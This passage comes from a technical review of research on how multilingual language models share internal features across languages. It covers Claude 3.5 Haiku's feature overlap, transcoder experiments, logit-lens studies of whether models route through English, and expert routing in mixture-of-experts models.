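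Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on a wide range of topics into French and Chinese. For each version, they recorded every feature active on at least one token. They calculated the intersection over union of these feature sets for each paragraph, pair of languages and layer. As a baseline, they made the same comparison between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Overlap between translations is low in the first layers, higher in the middle and low again at the end. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to the outer layers converting between tokens and concepts, much as Tang and colleagues did for the Llama 2 profile. The highest mark on the published charts is an intersection over union of 0.3, so even in the middle layers well under half of the features active in either version were active in both. If both versions have the same number of active features,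 a value of 0.3 means that each shares 46% of its active features with the other.

The transcoder's design affects this profile. Ameisen and colleagues report that, for an analogy about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder placed all of that activity in layer 1. A concept that persists through many layers may therefore be counted only in the layer where it first appears, so Haiku's profile is not directly comparable with the neuron profiles of Llama 2 or BLOOM.

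### Haiku and an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues repeated the measurement on a smaller, 18-layer research model and found less overlap than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The difference between the models was largest for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet. English and French overlapped more than these pairs in both models. Perhaps some of the smaller model's English–French overlap comes from names and similar spellings, which help little with Chinese.

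Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the difference as "more than twice the proportion" of features shared between languages. It does not specify the language pair, the layer, or whether the baseline was subtracted. The ratio probably fits the pairs with Chinese better, because the difference was smaller for English and French.

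The two models also have different transcoders, which could produce a gap by themselves. The smaller model's largest transcoder has 10 million features, with 88 (0.0009%) active on an average token. The share in Haiku is 0.0008%, so chance overlap on a single token should be about the same. However, a larger transcoder tends to split a concept into several narrower features, which would lower Haiku's score. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* with two sizes of sparse autoencoder on Google's Gemma 3 27B. Overlaps were 2 to 4 percentage points lower in the larger one, which had sixteen times as many features.

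Differences between the transcoders are therefore unlikely to explain Haiku's higher overlap. Lindsey and colleagues go further and say that multilingual features make up a growing fraction of representations as models get larger. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, especially as they may differ in training data as well as size.

Splitting also means that overlap can miss mechanisms that languages share. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. If an English text and its translation activate two different features for one concept, the overlap score counts them as unrelated. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues call the amount of generalization they measure a lower bound.

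### Swapping parts of "the opposite of small"

To see what shared features do, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They traced each answer with an attribution graph, which shows the features active on one prompt and their direct effects on each other and on the output. They grouped features with similar roles by hand.

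The three graphs have a similar structure. One group of features responds to the idea of smallness and another to a request for an opposite. Together they activate features that promote words for "large". A separate group detects the prompt's language, for example from the opening quotation mark, and helps select a word in that language. The step from "opposite" to "large" seems to work by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to. Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they do not show how this step happens.

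The researchers then suppressed one group of features at a time and inserted a replacement. The multipliers in the table scale each feature's normal activation, so a negative multiplier makes the activation negative.

| Swap | Old features | New features | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Opposite" to "synonym" | −5× | +6× | "little" | "minuscule" | Chinese for "tiny" |
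| "Small" to "hot" | −0.5× | +1.5× | "cold" | "froid" | Chinese for "cold" |
| Language of the answer | −5× | +6× | Chinese for "big" | English "big" | French "grand" |

In the first two swaps, the new features came from an English prompt, but the model still produced a French word in the French sentence and a Chinese word in the Chinese one. This is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than overlap alone. The third swap changed the language of the answer but not its meaning, so the model handles meaning and output language at least partly separately.

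The intervention strengths call for some caution, because the synonym features took effect at about four times their normal activation in all three languages, and the reported results use six times. Lindsey and colleagues call this strength unnatural. It may be needed because the chosen features carry only part of the signal that Haiku normally uses. The model's answers were sensible and specific, which rules out a general breakdown. However, the test does not show that these features are sufficient at ordinary strength. Exchanging "small" for "hot" needed only 1.5 times the normal activation, so the evidence for those features is more direct.

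The example was also selected. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, without estimating how common it is. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with researchers from several organisations, report that other groups have since reproduced many of the original findings on small open models. They add that each graph traces a single prompt, so researchers have to infer a general procedure from many graphs.

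Anthropic's summary suggests that Haiku can learn something in one language and apply it in another. The swaps make this plausible, though they test how the trained model answers a question, not how it learns.

### Active in every language, influential in some

The groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual contain 27 features. Twenty of these were active on all three versions of the "small" prompt, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after pruning, which removes features with little influence on the answer.

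A feature counts as active whenever its value is above the threshold, however slightly. Its direct effect on another feature is

effect = activation × weight

where the weight describes the connection between the two on that prompt. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2.0 on the English prompt and 0.2 on the Chinese one, and the weight is the same. It is active in both languages, but its effect in Chinese is a tenth as large. The weight can also differ, because it depends partly on where the model attends. And even a strong effect may lead to features that matter little for the final word in that language.

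Pruning adds up each feature's influence along every path to the output and keeps the features with the most influence. Ameisen and colleagues' default setting removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. On one prompt about an acronym, the default kept 55 nodes, a looser setting kept 137 and a stricter one kept 27. The figure of 10 out of 27 would also change with the setting. A feature that narrowly misses the cutoff in Chinese is counted the same as one with no influence there.

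A few shared features can also account for much of an answer. Lindsey and colleagues examined three more prompts in the same languages, about the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. For each prompt, the important features they selected that were active in every language made up between 0.8% and 2.6% of the nodes in a graph, yet between 10% and 58% of the paths passed through them. Shared features could therefore contribute heavily to some answers even with an intersection over union of 0.3 or less, because that score gives every active feature equal weight.

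### English as the default output

The graphs suggest that Haiku produces English words more directly than words in other languages. The multilingual features that promote words for "large" often have stronger direct effects on the English words than on those in other languages. French and Chinese answers depend more on additional features that promote words for "large" in the language of the answer.

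The features for an English quotation mark have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the features that promote the English word. They mainly promote the word indirectly, by suppressing other features that would make it less likely. One of them, for example, most strongly suppresses a feature that promotes words for "large" in Romance languages such as French and suppresses them in other languages, especially English.

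Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku has genuinely multilingual features, especially in its middle layers, with English as the default output. This is weaker than the disputed claim that models translate everything into English before working on it. An English default would help explain why Tang and colleagues found so few English-specific neurons in Llama 2, although their entropy score probably missed some.

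The evidence for the default comes mostly from connections in the graphs, which a cross-layer transcoder can misrepresent. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true workings are known, where the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step routes that gave the same behaviour. The study also reports preliminary signs of similar discrepancies in real language models. An apparently direct effect on the English word may therefore be a longer route in Haiku itself. The three swaps are less vulnerable to this problem because they changed Haiku's own activity, but they do not isolate the double negative. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether a model trained more evenly on different languages would have a default.

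### Why longer texts overlap more

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that overlap between translations rises with sample length. Its notes consider two explanations. The score may include activity unrelated to meaning, such as weak spurious activations or features that track position in the text. Alternatively, the model may build a fuller representation as it processes more text, with more of it shared by both languages.

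Pooling activity over a whole text, as noted earlier, can produce such a rise by chance. If every feature fires at random on 0.1% of tokens, the probability that a given feature fires at least once in n tokens is

p = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

and the chance overlap between two texts of that length is again p / (2 − p).

| Tokens in each text | Features active at least once | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0005 |
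| 10 | 1.0% | 0.005 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.46 |

Haiku's features fire much less often than this on average. With 235 of 30 million active at a time, the average feature fires on about 0.0008% of tokens. If every feature fired at that rate, the chance overlap between two 1,000-token texts would be about 0.004. But some features fire far more often than others, and the frequent ones produce most of the chance overlap. Suppose that 100,000 features fired on 0.1% of tokens and the rest all fired equally often, with the average still at 235 active features per token. Chance overlap would then be about 0.02 for 100-token texts and 0.11 for 1,000-token texts.

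In practice the rise should be somewhat slower, because a feature often stays active over several neighbouring tokens, so a text of 1,000 tokens gives it fewer than 1,000 independent chances to fire.

Anthropic compared the first and last sentences of paragraphs in English and French to choose between its two explanations. First and last sentences are about the same length on average, so accumulation over more tokens should affect both equally. If the model builds a fuller representation as it reads, features should overlap more between the two languages on the last sentences, and they did.

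The second test was the baseline of unrelated sentences mentioned earlier, in which first sentences overlapped more than last ones. Anthropic takes both results as support for the idea that the model has a richer understanding later in the text. Early on it has little context, so its activity is more generic and overlaps even between unrelated openings.

The tests are good evidence that context matters, since sentence length cannot explain the difference between first and last sentences. They also count against the explanation that some features respond to the end of any paragraph, because such features would raise the overlap between unrelated last sentences, and that overlap was lower.

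However, they do not show how much of the original trend comes from context. Comparing sentences of similar length controls for accumulation but does not measure it, and both processes could operate in a long text. Measuring unrelated paragraphs at each length would help separate them.

"Richer understanding" is also only one possible explanation of the results. A paragraph has established its subject by the last sentence, and features for that subject may simply remain active. That would raise overlap between translations and lower it between paragraphs on different subjects, even if the model did not process the last sentence any more deeply. The tests also left out Chinese, where names and similar spellings contribute less to the overlap.

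Text length is unlikely to have created the middle peak in the March results, because every layer processed the same paragraphs and any layer that is simply more active should show up in the baseline. But the height of the peak does depend on paragraph length. Translations can also differ in token count. In Karne's sample, sentences that averaged 26 tokens in English averaged 45 in Serbian Cyrillic. Features have more chances to activate on the longer version, and a difference in size between the two sets of active features caps their intersection over union.

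### Overlap at a single token

Karne avoided accumulating features across tokens by recording them only at the last token of each sentence. The study took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations and used sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features at each of the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. It compared each English sentence with a Russian paraphrase, so the two texts differed in language, script and wording. The baseline was an unrelated Russian sentence of similar length.

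Overlap fell over the first few layers, rose to a peak of 0.57 in the lower middle of the network and then declined towards the output. The mean overlap across all layers was 0.34, which is a fairer comparison than the peak with the baseline average of 0.13. Most of the sentences presumably end in a full stop, so the two versions would share a token, but so would the unrelated pairs. Overlap also peaked in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, so a middle peak appears in other models, with a different kind of learned feature, and without counting activity over a whole text.

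The way tokens were combined had a large effect on measured overlap. When Karne averaged over all the tokens in a sentence, mean overlap rose from 0.34 to 0.46. Taking the maximum of each element across tokens pushed overlap above 0.94 in every comparison, which hid the differences between them. Lindsey and colleagues counted a feature as active if it fired anywhere in a paragraph, yet Haiku's published values are far lower, so the size of this effect depends on the model and the features.

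Karne also tested whether features active in two languages extend to a third. The study used features that fired on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase and whose automatically written labels described content. At layer 16, these features failed to fire on 21% of the Serbian versions, compared with 15% of English paraphrases. By layer 53, the failure rate rose to 30% in Serbian and fell to 7% in English. Karne suggests that the features work less well in Serbian because it is rarer in training data. A feature that fires in both English and Russian, or in all three languages in the Haiku study, may therefore be much less reliable in a language with less training text.

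## Models trained on chosen language mixtures, with and without English

Overlap peaks in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. The researchers who measured this could not vary the models' training text, so the peak might depend on the dominance of English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2026, first released in November 2025), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained their own small models on mixtures that ranged from 0% to 90% English. Features were most widely shared in the middle layers of the 12-layer models whatever the mixture, but not in a 4-layer model. The most likely explanation is that the first layers process the words of a particular language and the last layers produce them, which leaves the middle layers for what languages have in common. Researchers still disagree about whether the shared representation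 in the middle layers is a kind of English in models trained mostly on English.

### Nine small models and their features

Eight of the nine models trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four of these had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters and trained on web text. The other four had 4 layers and about 69 million parameters and trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, in translation. In each group of four, English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other languages divided the rest equally. The ninth model had 12 layers and trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Each 12-layer model saw about 3.55 billion tokens, so only about 89 million were Arabic in the 90% English mixture.

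Tokenizers usually give more words their own token in the language with the most training text. Harrasse and colleagues trained their tokenizer on the same amount of text in all five languages so that this imbalance would not distort the comparison.

For each model, they then trained a cross-layer transcoder, the same kind of tool Lindsey and colleagues used on Haiku. In the 12-layer models, the transcoder turns the 768 numbers that enter each feed-forward block into 24,576 feature values, nearly all of them zero, and uses the active features to reconstruct the output of that block and every later one.

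The quantity that training minimizes has three parts:

loss = reconstruction error + penalty for active features + penalty for dead features

The penalty for active features keeps their number small, and the penalty for dead features, which never activate, pushes them back into use. The researchers trained the transcoder on equal amounts of activity from each language, because training mostly on English activity would produce mostly English features. They stopped training once the transcoder explained more than 70% of the variance in the feed-forward blocks' outputs, so the analysis misses up to 30% of that variance.

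### A score for every feature

Harrasse and colleagues measured how multilingual a feature is by taking the 100 short sequences that activate it most strongly and calculating the share from each language. The score is the entropy of these shares, as in Tang and colleagues' method for neurons, but divided by the maximum possible entropy so that it runs from 0 (one language only) to 1 (all five equally). A feature split evenly between French and German scores 0.43. A feature with 80 French sequences and 5 from each other language scores slightly higher, at 0.48, although most people would call it a French feature.

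The score for a layer is an average over its features, weighted by how often each one fires. This average covers every feature that fires, whereas the counts of language-specific neurons include only the most selective 1%. But a feature active on half of all tokens counts 500 times as much as one active on 0.1% of them, so the average describes the features active on a typical token. A layer could hold thousands of rarely used features for Arabic words, which take up capacity, and still have a high score.

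### Low, high, lower

In all the 12-layer models, the score is low in the first layers, rises sharply towards the middle and falls again before the output. The model without English follows the same pattern and peaks at layers 5 and 6, counting from 0. Harrasse and colleagues also found this rise and fall in Meta's much larger Llama 3.2 1B, except that the score jumps in the last layer. They attribute the jump to how the transcoder was trained. In the 4-layer model, all layers have similar scores.

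The low start comes largely from vocabulary, because most features in layer 0 respond to a single token and most tokens belong mainly to one language. When the researchers scored features on a large general sample instead of their top 100 sequences, the overall shape stayed the same, but the earliest layers changed most. Some features that mostly detect one token also fire weakly on unrelated tokens in other languages, which makes them look more multilingual than they are.

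The role of the early layers is clearest in Arabic. Even with the balanced tokenizer, an Arabic word is split into 1.97 tokens on average, compared with 1.53 for an English word, and 89% of the Arabic pieces have no meaning of their own, compared with 58% of the English ones. For example, the tokenizer splits the Arabic for "radar", *al-radar*, into *al-r*, *ad* and *ar*. According to Harrasse and colleagues, the layers up to layer 3 reassemble such words before the model can use their meaning. In their examples, the more a language's words are split, the weaker the connections from its tokens to the features that produce the right answer (a correlation of −0.82). The signal from Arabic tokens still reaches the shared features in the middle layers, but it is weaker.

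An unchanged average can also hide gaps in individual languages. Given the prompt "The opposite of 'men' is" in Arabic, the model trained on 90% English text lacked a group of features for the pair "men and women" that it used in most of the other languages. The model trained on 50% English, with 12.5% Arabic instead of 2.5%, did use the group in Arabic. Adding the missing features by hand made the 90% English model answer correctly.

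The fall towards the output has a different cause. In the last layers, a few features for each language fire on 50–100% of that language's tokens. The layer average weights features by frequency, so these few can lower it considerably. If ten features are active on a token, and three are language features that score 0 while the other seven score 0.9, the average is 0.63. Much of the late layers' activity could therefore still be shared.

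To test these features, the researchers set those of one language to zero and added those of another, using values from a translated prompt. The right word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, but it usually reached first place only after the researchers changed more features or searched for a suitable strength. The late features therefore influence the output language without fully controlling it. Their activity can be predicted linearly from early features and from the tokens themselves, which means that information about the language passes through the shared middle layers.

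Harrasse and colleagues report that 77–84% of the features specific to other languages are also specific to English. But they define a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could therefore be specific to two languages only if its activating sequences were split exactly evenly between them, so the overlap should be close to zero. The published percentages must come from some other calculation and are best left aside.

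### How far the architecture explains the peak

Harrasse and colleagues conclude that shared middle layers are "an architectural property rather than a consequence of language dominance". Their experiments support the part about dominance fairly well, since the profile hardly changes between 20% and 90% English and remains without any English. However, only one model had no English, and the researchers did not systematically test how much their results vary between training runs.

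The claim about architecture goes further than the evidence. The 12-layer models all have the same architecture, so comparing them cannot show what it contributes. They also share a training objective, a tokenizer and most of their languages, any of which could help produce the peak. Only the 4-layer models have a different architecture, but they also have fewer than half as many parameters and were trained only on simple stories. Their flat profile could come from the depth, the size or the stories. Training a 4-layer model on the web text, or a 12-layer model on the stories, would help separate these explanations.

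Older work suggests that depth matters for transfer between languages but is not enough. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (K, Wang and colleagues, 2019) trained BERT models on two languages at a time and found that transfer between them depended heavily on depth and the number of parameters, but hardly at all on the number of attention heads. Depth also improved performance within one language, so deeper models may transfer better partly because they are better models in general.

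After varying the model, K and colleagues varied the languages. They created "Fake-English" by shifting the code of every character in English text, so it shared no word pieces with the other language. In further versions, they shuffled the words of both languages during training or replaced the other language's text with random words drawn at their normal frequencies. The table shows accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, after training on this task in English or Fake-English only. Guessing would score about 33%.

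| Language tested | With English | With Fake-English | Fake-English, words heavily shuffled | Fake-English, word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% | 62.5% | 35.4% |
| Russian | 66.4% | 65.7% | 53.6% | 34.4% |
| Hindi | 60.1% | 59.6% | 43.1% | 36.3% |

Removing every shared word piece reduced transfer by at most 1.4 points. Removing word order reduced it much more, and transfer almost disappeared when only word frequencies were kept. A model given random words cannot learn the language, so the last column overstates how much transfer depends on shared structure. But the same architecture produced good or poor transfer depending on how much structure the two languages shared, which is hard to explain by architecture alone.

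Sharing also peaked in the middle layers in an independent test with larger models. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four 24-layer models with 1.4 billion parameters on English and Finnish, two unrelated languages. Sentences paired with their translations made up between 0% and 5% of the training text. The peak appeared in all four models, and the paired sentences made little difference. In layers 14 and 15, close to 60% of neurons were nearly useless for telling the two languages apart.

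Their baselines show that such results need care, since translated sentences had more similar vectors than unrelated sentences even in an untrained model, perhaps because translations share names and numbers. A correlation measure that allows for a linear transformation between the languages gave a clearer result, reaching about 0.7 in the middle layers of the trained models, well above both the untrained model and shuffled sentence pairs. The peak therefore comes from training, though architecture may influence where it appears. However, all four models were trained on 80% English, so they cannot replace a second test without English.

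### Why the middle

The results fit the explanation that Tang and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues gave for their own profiles, in which the outer layers convert between words and meaning. The first layers often have to combine several tokens into a word before they can represent its meaning. The last layers have to predict a particular token, and "dog" is wrong in a German sentence even if the meaning is right. In the middle layers, using the same features for every language saves capacity.

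This would explain why the peak does not require English, and why a very shallow network might lack one. A four-layer network may have no layers left between those that process the input words and those that select the output words. It also fits the exceptions in Harrasse and colleagues' attribution graphs, where features for predicting prepositions and determiners remained largely language-specific even in the middle layers. The choice between French "le" and "la" depends on French grammar, so a shared meaning helps little.

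The account must explain why BLOOM and Llama 3.1 have few language-specific neurons in their early layers. The entropy method used to count them ignores neurons that fire rarely, so it would never count a unit that detects a single German word. Early layers could therefore contain many units tied to the words of one language but very few that respond to the language as a whole, which would reconcile the neuron counts with the transcoder results. Applying both methods to one model would test this.

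### Neurons that move text into and out of the shared region

If the account is right, some components should move a sentence's vector away from the region typical of its language, and others should move it back. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) searched for neurons that do this in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, using Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian.

They first averaged the vectors of 1,000 sentences in each language at every layer, which gives the centre of that language's region. For the shared region, they used the midpoint between the centres for English and the other language. They then asked whether each neuron, on its own, moves a sentence closer to the target. If h is the vector just before the feed-forward block, a the neuron's activation, v the vector it adds to the output and C the target centre, then

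score = average of [cos(h + a v, C) − cos(h, C)]

where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. In layers 1 to 20 they looked for neurons that move text towards the shared centre ("Type 1"), and in layers 21 to 32 for neurons that move it back towards its own language ("Type 2"). They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of each type per language, about 0.2% of the total.

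The outward-moving Type 2 neurons lie mostly in the final layer and tend to be language-specific, so some of the language-specific neurons found in earlier studies may be of this type. Type 1 neurons mostly respond to several languages. In Llama 3, the intersection over union of the Type 1 sets was 0.75 for Dutch and Italian and 0.51 for Japanese and Korean. For the Type 2 sets, it was 0.51 and 0.37. The value expected by chance would be only about 0.04, even if all 1,000 neurons in each set were in the same layer.

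When Tezuka and Inoue switched off the Type 1 neurons, the middle-layer vectors of a sentence and its translation were hardly more similar than those of two unrelated sentences. Switching off random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. They also tested Llama 3 on factual questions that it had originally answered fairly well, scoring each answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the correct one.

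| Language | Original score | Change without Type 1 neurons | Change without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

These neurons clearly matter, but the pattern across languages is the reverse of what the hypothesis suggests. Dutch and Italian sentences start close to the English ones, so they should depend least on these neurons to reach the shared region. Japanese and Korean sentences start far away, so switching the neurons off should reduce performance most in those languages. Perhaps the neurons found for Dutch and Italian do something that processing any text requires. Switching them off while the model answers English questions would test this directly.

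The study also assumes that English is the shared region, since it defines the region's centre as the midpoint between English and another language. It can show that neurons move text towards English and back, but not whether English is the right description of where the text goes. In its plots, Japanese and Korean never fully merge with English, even in the middle layers, which suggests some distance between English and where their text goes.

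### Whether the shared middle is English

Much of the evidence for English's role inside multilingual models comes from the logit lens, the method *Language Arithmetics* used to convert each layer's vectors directly into words, as if that layer were the last. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied it to Llama 2. They chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read off the probability of each. When the 70-billion-parameter model translated a word such as French "fleur" into Chinese, neither the English nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability in the first 40 of its 80 layers. The English "flower" was more likely than the Chinese word from layer 41 to 70, and the Chinese word became more likely only in the last ten layers.

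Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers represent concepts rather than translate through English, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to those of other languages because the model has seen so much English. The logit lens can only output tokens, so it would show such a concept as the nearest word, which is usually English. Until about layer 70, the model's internal vectors were only about a fifth as closely aligned with the vectors it uses to score possible next tokens as those are with one another. Most of what an internal vector contained therefore had no bearing on the choice of the next word, and the lens cannot detect that part. The detour through English was also less pronounced for languages with more tokens of their own, so the tokenizer may account for part of it.

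Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a stronger role for English. They had four models write ordinary sentences and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in intermediate layers. For Mandarin text, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which was trained on 23 languages. English equivalents usually appeared for nouns and verbs. They rarely appeared for determiners and prepositions in Llama and Aya, a pattern similar to that in the attribution graphs for the small models.

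They also steered the models towards a topic by adding a vector to their internal activity. Vectors made from English sentences worked better than those made from sentences in the language the model was writing. Schut and colleagues reason that if the middle layers were language-neutral, vectors from any language should work about equally well. This test avoids the blind spot of the logit lens, but a model trained mostly on English may represent topics more cleanly when it reads English, and a cleaner vector would steer better even in a neutral space. The vectors for the same topic in different languages were in fact fairly similar.

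The case for language-neutral concepts rests on experiments that copy a model's internal activity from one prompt into another. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B translate "book" from German to Italian and "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the vector at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, and recorded the model's answer.

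| Layer copied | Answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| Later layers | "book" in Italian |

In layers 12 to 16 the copied vector carried the language of the answer but not yet its meaning, so the two can vary separately. Dumas and colleagues then took the vectors for one concept from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and replaced the concept in the French-to-Chinese prompt with their average. If each vector is the sum of a concept part and a language part, then

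average = concept part + average of the language parts

and the concept should survive. If concept and language were inseparable, averaging should produce a muddle. The model translated the average better than a vector from a single language, and six other models also improved.

This is stronger evidence for a common representation than the logit lens provides, because the model has to use the vector, not just contain it. But it reveals little about whether that representation is biased towards English. If the vectors for "lemon" in all five languages were biased that way, their average would be too, and it would translate equally well. The test also covers only simple, mostly concrete words, and Dumas and colleagues note that concepts specific to one language might behave differently.

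Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, extended the evidence to grammar. They trained probes to detect properties such as plural, past tense or gender in up to 23 languages from the activity of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They then identified the 32 sparse-autoencoder features that most influenced each probe. For the same property, the sets for different languages overlapped by up to 50%. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Removing every feature shared by at least two languages cut the probes' average accuracy in Llama to 61%, and removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features cut it to 64%.

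These results cover only one layer, in the middle of the network. Because the autoencoders learned from mostly English text, they may have missed features for grammar that English lacks, such as Finnish cases, which would make the remaining features look more widely shared. Brinkmann and colleagues expect the concepts to lean towards how English treats them. Wendler and colleagues agree, and there is similar evidence that Haiku has shared features with English as the default output.

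Changing the training text better shows how much of this is due to English. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) repeated the logit-lens test in Japanese. Llama showed English in its middle layers, but Swallow, a model with further training on Japanese, showed a noticeable amount of Japanese there. In LLM-jp, which was trained on both languages, almost no English appeared when the model repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) found English words in the middle layers of Llama 3 and Aya Expanse during translation, but none in mGPT, which was trained on a more balanced mixture. mGPT is also much smaller, so the mixture may not be the only reason for the difference.

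The same study gives a reason to doubt that even Llama first composes an answer in English. When Llama 3 translated "the red apple" from German into French, the logit lens showed the English word "apple" in its middle layers, not "red". French puts the noun first (*pomme rouge*), so the model had already adopted French word order while the words were still English. In *Separating Syntax from Language*, copying activity from a prompt for Dutch "red chair" into one for French "green car" changed the answer from *voiture* ("car") to *verte* (French "green") at layer 14, to *groene* (Dutch "green") at layer 17 and to *rode* (Dutch "red") at layer 19. Word order again changed first, then language, then content. This order held in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type, although the separate effect of word order was modest, and negligible in mGPT.

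Harrasse and colleagues show that shared representations can form in a model's middle layers without English, so English is not necessary for them. Their score does not measure whether those layers favour English in a model trained mostly on it, because a feature that fires equally in all five languages scores 1 even if it mainly promotes English words. They accept that such models may still favour English.

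Removing the dominant language does not necessarily make the middle layers neutral either. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained on the same English documents plus one of eight additional languages. The additional language changed where the models placed English concepts relative to one another, and on average the differences were largest in the middle layers. The longer training due to a second language did not explain these differences. The shared region seems to depend on every language in the mixture, including those a model is not using at the time.

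## Which experts languages share in mixture-of-experts models

Most of the models discussed so far send every token through the same feed-forward blocks, so researchers have to decide how active a neuron or feature must be before they count it as used by a language. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to only a few experts, so the routing shows which experts each language uses. Languages tend to use the most similar sets of experts in the middle layers. In most of the models tested, they use clearly different experts near the output, but the separation is less consistent near the input.

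### Comparing routing on translated text

At each layer, the router multiplies a token's vector h by a learned matrix W, which gives one score per expert:

z = W h

The few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Training often penalizes uneven use of the experts.

The router selects specific experts for each token, so identifying the experts a token uses requires no activity threshold. But a list of every expert used over a whole text would barely distinguish one language from another, because even a router choosing 8 of 128 experts at random would use 99.8% of them within 100 tokens. Researchers therefore compare how often, or how strongly, each language uses each expert.

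In October 2025, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, made this comparison for four open models.

| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Experts chosen per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 16 | 64 | 8 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 32 | 16 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 |

They ran English sentences from FLORES and their translations into 12 languages through each model. For every sentence and layer, they converted the router's scores into proportions and averaged these over the tokens, which gives a distribution q over the experts. They then compared each translation's distribution, q₁, with that of the English sentence, q₂:

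divergence = (H(m) − H̄) / (log E − H̄)

Here m is the average of q₁ and q₂, H is entropy, H̄ is the average of H(q₁) and H(q₂), and E is the number of experts. The result is 0 if both sentences use the experts in the same proportions. The denominator accounts for routing becoming more concentrated in later layers, which leaves more room for two distributions to differ.

As a side effect, this correction lowers the score when sentences concentrate their weight on fewer experts. With 128 experts, two sentences with no experts in common score 1 if each spreads its weight evenly over 64, but only 0.25 if each concentrates on 8. The same degree of separation therefore scores lower in later layers, where routing is more concentrated, than in early ones.

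In Qwen3, every language's expert routing diverged from that of English most in the first and last layers and least in the middle. The late rise appeared even though the measure understates it, so it is probably real. GPT-OSS had a similar profile, with more divergence in the first layers than in the last. Phi-3.5-MoE fits this pattern only if its first two layers are excluded, because its first layer sends all languages to the same few experts. Bandarkar and colleagues found no explanation for this. In OLMoE, which was trained for English, French and Chinese showed the pattern clearly, but most other languages did not.

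A simpler measure also gives stronger evidence for the late separation than for the early one. Zheng and colleagues calculated the intersection over union between each language's most-used experts and those most used for English at each layer.

| Language | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Thai | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
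| Bengali | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Swahili | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Overlap falls sharply in the late layers for all five languages. Between the early and middle layers, it hardly changes for Russian and Japanese but clearly rises for other languages in the same study, such as Korean and Finnish.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. They counted how often the router selected each expert and did not correct for entropy. Similarity between languages was again highest in the middle layers and lower at both ends, and it varied less across layers for related languages than for unrelated ones. The Qwen3 result therefore does not depend on the measure. However, this is little evidence that it holds more widely, because the model was the same and the reading-comprehension passages also come from FLORES.

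### Similar routing and better performance

Bandarkar and colleagues also found that models answer reading questions better in languages whose middle-layer routing is closer to that of English. In OLMoE's middle layers, the correlation between accuracy and divergence from English routing ranged from −0.80 to −0.95. In GPT-OSS, it ranged from −0.40 to −0.60. For Bambara, where the models did little better than guessing, divergence stayed high throughout the network.

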